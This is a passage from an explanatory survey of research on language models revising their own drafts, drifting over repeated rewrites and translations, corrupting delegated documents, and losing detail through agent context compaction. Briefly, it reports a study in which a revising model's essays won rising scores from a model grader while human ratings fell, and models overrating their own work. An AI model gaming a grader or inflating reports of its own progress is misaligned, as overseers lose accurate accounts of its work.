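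## Does a model improve its work by revising its own drafts?

Self-refinement needs only a finished model, whereas iterated amplification needs a person to split up questions and a round of training to pass on what the team worked out. In *Self-Refine*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used their own feedback to revise their drafts on seven tasks, including speeding up code, responding in a dialogue, solving math problems and writing a passage that used every word on a list. On the word-list task, the model might name the missing words in its feedback and then add them in the next draft.

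On most tasks, the final version scored roughly 5 to 40 percentage points higher than a single draft. Much of the gain came early. On the word-list task, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round, then to 46.7 and 49.7 in the next two. Math hardly benefited (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%) because the feedback usually identified no errors.

When a model reviews its own draft without outside information, its feedback depends only on the task, the draft and what the model already knows, so it can't supply a fact missing from all three. A second pass can still help by adding computation, especially when checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, it's hard to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but easy to check that 97 and 89 do. If checking is as hard as solving, the model may approve its mistakes or introduce errors into correct work.

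### Knowing when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied revision without outside help, or *intrinsic self-correction*. Earlier papers that reported large gains on reasoning tests, including about 15% on common-sense questions, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The program ended the loop as soon as the model's answer was correct, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

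Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without this stopping rule:

| Model and test | First answer | Stops when correct | One round, unaided | Two rounds, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

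The stopping rule helps so much that random guessing would do almost as well. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options, and guessed once more if that was wrong, it would have scored about 88%.

Unaided revision fixed some mistakes. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the quarter twice and got 9 bags, then noticed the error on review and corrected the answer to 12. But when it changed a math answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Accuracy fell much more on common-sense questions, probably because the wrong options sound plausible and a request to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also had a large effect. Llama 2's math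 accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round with the default request, but only to 58.0% when the request was to verify the answer and explain.

Some earlier gains from revision also came from poor first prompts. The original prompt for the word-list task did not clearly tell the model to use *all* the words, but the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 on its first draft, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

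Revision also takes several calls to the model, so a fair comparison allows the alternative the same number. A related method, in which three copies of a model debate their answers, scored 83.0% on grade-school math using nine responses. A simple vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

### When the author is also the judge

If a model is to decide when to stop, it has to grade its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice* (a paper about language models, not the novel), measured how accurate those grades are. They define *self-bias* as the average gap between the model's score for its own text, $s_i$, and an outside measure of quality, $q_i$:

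$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - q_i).$$

An average can hide large errors that cancel out. If a model underrates three texts by 1 point each and overrates a fourth by 3, the bias is zero. Their other statistic, *distance skewness*, measures how lopsided the gaps $x_i = s_i - q_i$ are around zero:

$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}, \qquad D = \sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|, \qquad S = \sum_{i,j}|x_i + x_j|.$$

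$D$ is the sum of the distances between all pairs of gaps, and $S$ is the same sum after flipping the sign of one gap in each pair. The skewness is 0 when the gaps are symmetric around zero and 1 when the model overrates (or underrates) every text by the same amount. For the four texts above, it is 1/3.

Xu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, for up to ten rounds. The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, wrote passages using about 30 given words, and solved competition math problems. A perfect translation scored 0, with 1 point subtracted for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. The outside measure of translation quality was usually BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a human one. For the other tasks, a program checked whether the passage used every given word or whether the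 final answer was right.

Self-bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks. To check the result for translation, a graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations per model from the start and from round ten:

| Model | Bias at start | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness at start | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |
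| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |

The translations themselves showed no measurable improvement. In one example, the Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes, but GPT-4's first translation described four rats that developed it. Over two rewrites, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but didn't correct these errors. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11.

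This example also suggests why fluency can improve when correctness doesn't. A model can judge fluency from the English alone, but to find the rats it has to understand the Yoruba, which it has already misread once. The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds, as scored by an automatic measure.

Part of the growth in bias comes from the rule for keeping rewrites. The program kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the model's score could never fall. If the real quality stays flat, the gap between score and quality grows with each rewrite kept, even if the model's scores are merely noisy and don't favor its own writing. Using the model's scores to pick the best of several independent drafts has the same effect. Llama 2's bias was 8.75 for a single translation but 20.9 for the one it scored highest out of 32.

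Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from a different system, with no instruction to improve them and no selection. The paraphrases got lower BLEURT scores than the originals, but the scores the models gave them didn't fall to match. BLEURT may have penalized some paraphrases just for using different words from the human translation, so the experiment is only moderate evidence that models favor their own style.

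It was easier to check whether a draft used every word on a list. About 2% of GPT-3.5's first drafts did, rising to about 20% by round five. The gains then stopped, while the model's estimate of its progress was much higher than the actual figure.

Larger models had less self-bias. The bias of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 leveled off after round five, while that of the 7- and 13-billion versions kept growing. Outside feedback helped much more. A separate program compared each translation with the human one and gave the model the location, type and severity of each error, but no instructions for fixing it. All three models tested then improved steadily. GPT-4's human-graded score for the rats sentence rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 was therefore already able to translate the sentence nearly correctly, but needed feedback that pointed out its errors.

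### When is a second attempt worth it?

These models date from 2023, and later work gives a more useful answer than a flat yes or no. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the *recovery rate* $R$, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, from the *harm rate* $H$, the share of right answers that it spoils. If first answers have accuracy $A$, one round changes accuracy by

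$$(1-A)R - AH.$$

Revision therefore helps only when $A$ is below $R/(R+H)$. A strong model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil, so even a low harm rate can cancel the benefit. On yes-or-no reading questions, for example, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it lost accuracy because it started at 89%, above its break-even point of about 87%. Olmo 3.1 32B fixed only 20.7% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones, and it gained 1.7 points from a start of 86%.

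If both rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy after $t$ rounds is

$$A_t = A^* - \alpha^t (A^* - A_0), \qquad A^* = \frac{R}{R+H}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - R - H.$$

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula of this form, which is the drift model with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. Accuracy moves towards the break-even point from either side and stays there, so the loop is stable, but a strong model's accuracy may settle below where it started. Real rates won't stay quite constant. A model probably fixes its easiest mistakes first, which lowers $R$ in later rounds, and it may copy errors from the drafts it reads.

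A single revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of 29 open models and three tests: 20 of 28 on reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school math, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most in math, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. Its first score was very low for such easy problems, so the first attempt may not have given the model enough room to reason.

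Zhang also tried five revision prompts with 11 models on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and prompts that pushed harder for a change lowered it more. Revising only selected answers can help, but choosing them is hard. A program that used Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to select which ones to revise raised accuracy on the reading questions from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising all of them lowered it to 72.3%. For a Qwen3 coding model on the cause-and-effect questions, a similar program left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

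Revision seems to help a model much more when it can easily check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. One unaided revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with as many as 13.25% of the questions in two broader reasoning tests. Across subtasks of one of those tests, gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

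Stav and colleagues' results show that the title of the 2023 paper is now too broad. However, they did not compare revision with a vote among independent answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rereading the draft rather than simply trying again.

### Reasoning models and long loops

Reasoning models often review an answer before giving it, so they already do some revision within a single response. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight such models did after first reaching an answer to a math problem. Further reasoning only confirmed the answer in over 90% of cases, and the share in which it corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. This extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would presumably be more useful.

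Longer loops have given very different results. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a vote among independent answers steadily improved. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) likewise reports that small models, including reasoning models, can lose accuracy as self-correction goes on.

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with a small, 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It verified and rewrote its solutions to 60 competition problems over many rounds. The team ran several of these loops in parallel and took a vote among their final answers. The model's average accuracy rose by 6.5% on the 2024 problems and 9.0% on the 2025 ones. A vote among 128 independent attempts had failed on nine of the problems, and the loops solved five of those. One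 took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens of reasoning.

The formula above helps explain how both results can be true. For a given problem, a loop ends up mostly right if the model fixes wrong solutions more often than it spoils right ones, even if both are rare. GPT-OSS-20B, which is unusually sensitive to wrong drafts, may have spoiled right solutions more often than it fixed wrong ones. The vote also helps because right solutions all arrive at the same number, while wrong ones often arrive at different numbers, so the vote can pick the right answer even when most of the loops are wrong. That advantage disappears for tasks such as essays, where good answers don't match one another.

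The strongest models have done well with more careful loops. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Huang and Yang that accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row by the model that wrote it, and stops after ten failures in a row. Models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with this method. Small open models do less well with it because they often fail their own checks, which ends the loop too early.

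*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to find faults in its own proofs. On difficult olympiad problems, its proofs improved substantially as the number of attempts rose from one to eight. But the grades came from 32 votes by the project's own verifier, so the measured gain could partly reflect self-bias. Still, these results contradict the view that models can't usefully check their own reasoning.

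### Work without an answer key

Many tasks have no single right answer, and a model revising its work has to work out what is missing. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, which included essays and bar exam questions as well as math. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, hidden from the model being tested. A response got credit only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every item.

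| Model | First response | After five turns, unaided | After five turns, told which items it had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |

When models revised without feedback, their scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points across all the models. The last column overstates how much feedback would help in ordinary use, since a checklist written from the reference answer can reveal part of that answer. But Gemini still reached 75.8% when it saw only the full checklist and wasn't told which items it had missed. When models were told about only half of the items they had to fix, they fixed those and mostly left the rest unchanged. This closely matches the 2024 translation experiment, in which models could fix errors that they couldn't find.

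There were exceptions. Unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's score on law questions by 7.8 points and Gemini's by 5.0, while GPT-5 revised law answers poorly but did better in math. All of these models are at least a year old, so the gap may be different in newer ones.

A language model's grades can be an unreliable measure of whether revision improves an essay. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one call to a language model revised essays and another graded them. Over the rounds, the grades rose while human ratings fell. No training took place, so the revising model adapted to the grader only through the text in its input.

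A more recent experiment had more favorable results, but its evidence about quality is weaker. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, telling it to keep every claim and number. At the most predictable setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the tenth about 0.03%. On average, an abstract stopped changing after fewer than three rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts, chose the last version every time and found no change in meaning.

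An abstract is a favorable case because the original text already contains all the facts and the model only has to express them well. But no human readers judged the revisions, and two language models may share tastes that people don't. The small final edits don't show that the text improved either, since a model stops editing when it has no more changes to suggest, whether or not the text is right. For example, GPT-4 had given the four rats a perfect score and would have stopped there.

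## What happens to style and facts when a model rewrites a text many times?

An abstract that GPT-5.5 returns unchanged is a fixed point, at least for that model and instruction. Different texts might reach different fixed points, each keeping its own style, or they might all end up sounding alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this in longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using a design from research on human culture in which people pass a story along a line and researchers record how it changes.

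The first call to a model receives a human-written text and an instruction. Each later call receives the same instruction and only the previous call's output. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Six models, 20 starting texts, three instructions and five runs of each combination produced 1,800 chains of 50 steps.

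Software measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length in characters after every step. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of how likely the text was to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1. Difficulty was roughly the years of schooling a reader would need, based on sentence length and the share of hard words.

### Attractors

An *attractor* is a state towards which different starting texts move. Toxicity gave the clearest example, since it quickly fell to almost zero. To estimate where an attractor lies and how strongly it pulls, Perez and colleagues took one property at a time and fitted a straight line between its value in the original text, $x_0$, and its value after 50 steps:

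$$x_{50} \approx I + s\,x_0.$$

If the next 50 steps follow the same line, and so on, and $s$ lies between −1 and 1, then the value approaches

$$l = \frac{I}{1-s}.$$

This is the attractor's *position*, and its *strength* is $1-s$. The differences between starting texts remain in full at a strength of 0, while at a strength of 1 the final value does not depend on the starting text.

As an invented example, suppose $I = 9$ and $s = 0.25$ for difficulty. The attractor's position is then 12 years of schooling and its strength is 0.75. A legal text that starts at 20 would reach 14 after 50 rewrites and 12.5 after 100, while a children's story that starts at 4 would rise to 10 and then 11.5. If every rewrite closed the same share of the gap, that share would be less than 3%, too little to notice in a single rewrite. In the drift model's terms, $\lambda$ would be about 0.97, but with distance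 measured from the attractor instead of the correct text. The chain is stable, but the text steadily loses what made the original different.

All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. But this definition is loose enough to include a slope of 0.95, at which texts would keep most of their differences for hundreds of steps. A straight line also fits some cases badly. With the two Llama 3 models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters, which a single attractor position can't describe. Still, attractor positions estimated from only the first ten steps agreed reasonably well with the values at step 50.

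Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. The attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Further tests that changed only how much freedom the instruction allowed confirmed the pattern, probably because a model that has to invent more of the text relies more on its own habits. Rephrasing is the closest of the three tasks to editing or summarizing, and the rephrased texts kept a spread of positivity close to that of the originals.

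The models differed in style. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini made them longer. Results after one step also did not reliably predict results later in the chain. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than the smaller Llama 3's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic.

### What one edit can change

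These properties describe how a text sounds more than what it claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined how a single edit affects an argument. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it, so the researchers could compare the student's revision with a model's revision of the same draft. They gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

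To compare the versions, they turned each essay into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way and in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region with no human essays. The shift was largest when a model completed or expanded an essay, but it was still considerable when the model was told to make only minimal edits or correct the grammar.

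In one essay, a student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the point and no longer supports the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently and gain their advantages. Abdulhai and colleagues report that edits tended to move essays towards support for the technology.

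An embedding also reflects tone and word choice, so the common direction doesn't measure meaning alone. The models certainly changed the style, using 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns even when told to make minimal edits. Students' own revisions usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The expert's comments may have encouraged some changes of content too, but they can't be the whole explanation, because emotional language shifted even more when the models did not see them.

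If repeated editing pulls essays toward an attractor, we would expect a single edit to move them in a common direction, but ten edits wouldn't necessarily move an essay ten times as far. In the experiment at the end of the previous section, GPT-5.5 revised abstracts under strict instructions, and the changes became tiny after a few rounds. In a chain like that, most of the damage might happen in the first edit.

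### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested factual accuracy over the longest chains of rewrites, in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They took 150 short documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) and had a model translate each one into another language and back into English 100 times. A program split the result into small factual claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each claim against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so it penalizes false claims but not omissions.

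One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 translated it into Thai and back:

| Round | What the English text reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | The lorry driver's fine, with damage to the car of up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A $50,000 fine for a bus, after a large rock fell from it and made cars swerve |
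| 50 | $50,000 in compensation for a bus, after a rock struck it and caused an explosion |
| 100 | $50,000 in compensation for a small car, after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |

The number 50,000 stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to the amount of a fine, and then to a compensation payment. Each version is plausible as a news story, so nothing in the text would lead the model to correct the error in a later round.

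French did much less damage than Thai. The table gives the average rate at which the factual score fell:

| Documents | Llama, French | Llama, Thai | Mistral, French | Mistral, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| News | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| Film scripts | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.039 |

Facts disappeared between 2.5 and 5.4 times as fast through Thai. These rates are useful only for comparison, because the score can't have kept falling at the same speed. It goes from 0 to 1, and a loss of 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would add up to 3.8. In the most complicated chains, which passed through four languages in every round, the score was already down to 0.054 after ten rounds, and it was 0.04 after 100.

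Mohamed and colleagues suggest that French does better because it resembles English and because models see more of it in training. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the alphabet doesn't seem to be the main cause. Vietnamese also uses Latin letters, but Mistral lost facts from the news items almost four times as fast through Vietnamese as through French. Using more than one model didn't reliably help. When the program picked Llama or Mistral at random for each translation between English and Thai, news items lost facts at a rate of 0.035, close to the rate for Mistral, the weaker model.

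*Temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, had a large effect. In a test that repeatedly translated 30 news items into French and back, the factual score at a temperature near zero fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. This is probably because a model at near-zero temperature gives nearly the same output every time it reads the same input, so once a text comes back from French unchanged, it will keep coming back unchanged. At a higher temperature, every round can introduce new mistakes. Perez and colleagues found a similar effect on style: a higher temperature strengthened the attractors when a model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it.

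Llama also kept more of the facts when prompted not to add, omit or modify any detail than when simply asked to translate.

Translation may distort a text more than ordinary rewriting does, because it involves a language the model knows less well. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also asked models to rephrase 30 news items in English while preserving the full meaning. The wording changed rapidly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling at round 100. They conclude that distortion is unavoidable, but the steady score at low temperature counts against that, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

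*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human society, also tested the effect of instructions by repeating an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. The earlier prompt told the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that phrase, the messages lost similarity to the original message significantly faster. So a chain can look faithful partly because the agents were told to be accurate, and a developer who leaves out that instruction may get a worse result than the published one.

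In the same experiment, agents given no instruction about accuracy did not differ significantly from agents told to be as *inaccurate* as possible ($p = 0.079$). Free retelling may really be that inaccurate, but the experiment measured similarity between embeddings, which may not distinguish well between a loose paraphrase and a false one.

### Making an edit and undoing it

People now ask models to edit working documents such as ledgers, recipes and code, usually with stronger models than these and more precise instructions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for this kind of editing. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and uses real documents of a few thousand tokens.

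A long series of edits is hard to grade because someone would have to write the correct version of the document after each one. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a new call then merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so a program can grade the result by comparing the two. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Each call includes the current files and some related but irrelevant documents, with no record of earlier calls.

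For each domain, a program extracts the document's contents and compares them item by item. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams does.

All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows the scores of six of them, where 100 means that the original came back intact. The last column shows where the score would have ended if every round trip had kept the same share of the document as the first:

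| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | If the first loss had repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 looked equally good after one round trip but ended almost 16 points apart, so a short test would have missed the difference.

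A model could score well on this test by leaving the document unchanged, because there would be nothing to undo. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. The model being tested had attempted all or part of the edit in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% it had attempted only part, which probably makes the scores slightly too high. But the edits are also harder than much everyday work, because each one transforms the document substantially and the benchmark leaves out simple additions that a model could undo by deleting them. Changing a single paragraph should do much less damage.

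### Why the loss slows down

The top three models kept far more than you would expect from the last column. If GPT 5.4 had lost 5.7% of what remained in every round trip, it would have ended at $0.943^{10}$, or about 56%, instead of 71.5%. Gemini would have ended at about 72% instead of 80.9%.

Uneven damage could produce this slowdown without any repair. Suppose that a third of the documents lost 17.1% of their remaining content in every round trip and the others lost nothing. The average loss in the first round trip would be 5.7%, as it was for GPT 5.4. The average score would then be 79.7 after five round trips and 71.8 after ten, close to the actual 79.4 and 71.5. The same effect makes the simple $p^t$ formula too pessimistic when tasks differ in difficulty. The benchmark also had only 5 to 10 different edits for each document and cycled through them, so later round trips may partly have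 affected content that was already damaged.

The loss continued, however, when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four GPT models. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions in this run to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100. Had it followed the invented example above, it would have levelled off at about 67, so some documents that survived the early rounds must have been damaged later. GPT 4.1 fell from 49.3 to 33.3 between interactions 20 and 100. The models kept introducing new errors even though the edits were the same as before.

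The average scores fall smoothly, but in most models' runs a document comes through several round trips almost intact and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a *critical failure*, and these failures account for about 80% or more of each model's total loss. Within 20 interactions, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini's had at least one. Stronger models had these failures later and less often, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

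This differs from the drift model, in which every stage adds the same small error. It also means that a typical user of GPT 5.4 would not see a loss of 28.5 points. Almost half of its runs had no critical failure, while others ended with serious damage. Checking the document after each edit could in principle prevent most of the loss by catching a small number of bad steps. This would be easy in the benchmark, where the correct result of a round trip is known, but in ordinary work nobody has a correct version of the edited document to compare it with.

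Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. A missing section may show up in a word count, but a ledger with a changed amount still has the right number of entries and looks normal.

### Domains, document length and tools

Python was the only domain in which most models were reliable, with 17 of the 19 preserving the code without loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored 98 or more in just 11 of the 52 domains. Models did better on code and highly structured records than on documents with a lot of varied prose, and better on local changes than on edits that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting and merging it.

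Scores fell more for longer documents, and the gap widened with more interactions. For GPT 5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions but 3.6 after 20. The final score was 91.4 for documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of 10,000. Irrelevant files also lowered scores more as the interactions continued. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after the first round trip, but by 6.3 at the end.

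Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by about 6 points on average. With tools, a model can run code or replace a single line instead of writing out the whole document again, but these models often rewrote files by hand anyway. They also had to read two to five times as much text. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and ended at 68.3 with tools instead of 71.5 without them, while GPT 4.1 ran code for only 10% and lost about 9 points.

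That result comes from a simple set-up, which the researchers did not try to optimize. They also left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would help most. A coding agent with good editing tools and tests to run might do considerably better. The benchmark also doesn't cover long sessions, so it doesn't measure any damage that compaction adds.

### Measuring the damage

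Writing a separate comparison program for each of 52 domains is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could replace these programs. They compared the programs' scores on 9,851 documents with those of several alternatives, including counts of shared words, similarity between embeddings, and GPT 5.4 as a judge. The judge came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean that it put the documents in the same order as the programs did.

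Much of that agreement came from easy cases in which the document had obviously shrunk or grown. Among documents within 20% of the original length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47, which accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the scores. Embeddings and model judges tended to give high scores to documents that resembled the original but contained serious errors, while measures based on shared words tended to penalize harmless changes in wording.

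The comparison treats the domain programs as correct, and errors in them may explain some of the disagreement. But the researchers also read documents with low scores and consistently found real loss. Their finding is a good reason to doubt the finer details of results from any telephone game that measures fidelity with embeddings alone. It is less of a problem for Mohamed and colleagues, who had the judge check one claim at a time instead of rating a whole document, although nobody tested that method on these documents.

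These scores are probably out of date. The loss after 20 interactions fell by two thirds in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, from 85.3 points to 28.5. If it kept falling at the same pace, a model from the end of 2026 would lose about 15 points, though this is a rough extrapolation from one family of models. If newer models improve as earlier ones did, most of the improvement will come from badly damaging fewer documents, and the documents they do damage may look no less convincing.

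## What do agents lose when they work from their own summaries?

In DELEGATE-52, each call received the current files with no record of earlier calls. A coding agent normally keeps such a record, and it grows with every file the agent reads and every command it runs. Eventually the agent's software has to shorten it, usually by compaction. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a session in which a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to fix an error in a program:

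1. The software sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools.
2. The model asks to read the file, then changes line 42 and runs the tests. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the history, which it sends again with every call.
3. The test output is so long that the history passes a set limit. The software asks the model for a summary.
4. The summary replaces the history, and the model continues from there.

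If the summary leaves out the failed tests, the agent may treat the error as fixed. When the context fills up again, it contains the first summary and the work done since, so the model writes the second summary partly from the first.

Most popular agents work this way, with variations. Google's Gemini CLI has the model write its summary in a fixed structure, and Claude Code tries simpler steps first, such as shortening large tool outputs. Claude Code users can also start compaction early, tell the model what to focus on, or summarize only part of a conversation. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compacts by default at 90% of the model's context limit and can first warn the model to save notes. OpenAI's developer guide, *Compaction*, uses a limit of 200,000 tokens in its example. OpenAI describes the compacted item as opaque and not meant for people to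 read, so users can't check it for omissions. Codex shows a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

The full record usually stays in storage, so the software could write a new summary from it before every request. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate the cost of doing this for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000. At Claude Fable 5's prices, reading the history costs $8 and writing the summary costs $5, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. A 10,000-token summary would take under three minutes to write, but the total cost would still be about $8.50 unless the provider discounted text it had recently processed. It would be cheaper to go back to the full record only when the context fills up, but once the record is longer than the model can read at once, the model would have to summarize it in parts.

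### Why a summary can't answer every question

Suppose a team chooses the database PostgreSQL over Redis. The client may have forbidden Redis after an outage, or the team may have rejected it only because of its price. In both cases, the summary could be "The team chose PostgreSQL over Redis." If the user later mentions that Redis has become cheaper and asks whether to switch, the right answer is no in the first case and perhaps yes in the second. A model that has only the summary can't tell which answer is right.

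Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMem*, give the general form of this argument. Let $C(H)$ be the summary of a history $H$. If

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2,$$

then the summary alone can't support a correct answer to any question on which the two histories differ. Such pairs must exist whenever there are more possible histories than possible summaries, and a summary of $B$ bits can take only $2^B$ forms. A slightly longer summary could have included the reason for rejecting Redis, but the model has to write it before anyone knows what the next question will be.

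Tirmazi and colleagues prove that summarizing data before knowing what question it must answer is equivalent to a standard problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice sees the data and sends Bob one message, which he must use to answer a question Alice never saw. For any given limit on the error rate, the shortest summary that meets it is exactly as long as the shortest message that does. Researchers have worked out that length for many kinds of question.

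A second compaction can't restore an answer that the first one lost, because its input is the first summary instead of the history. The agent can recover the answer only from another source, such as a file it rereads. Researchers don't yet know how quickly errors grow over many compactions.

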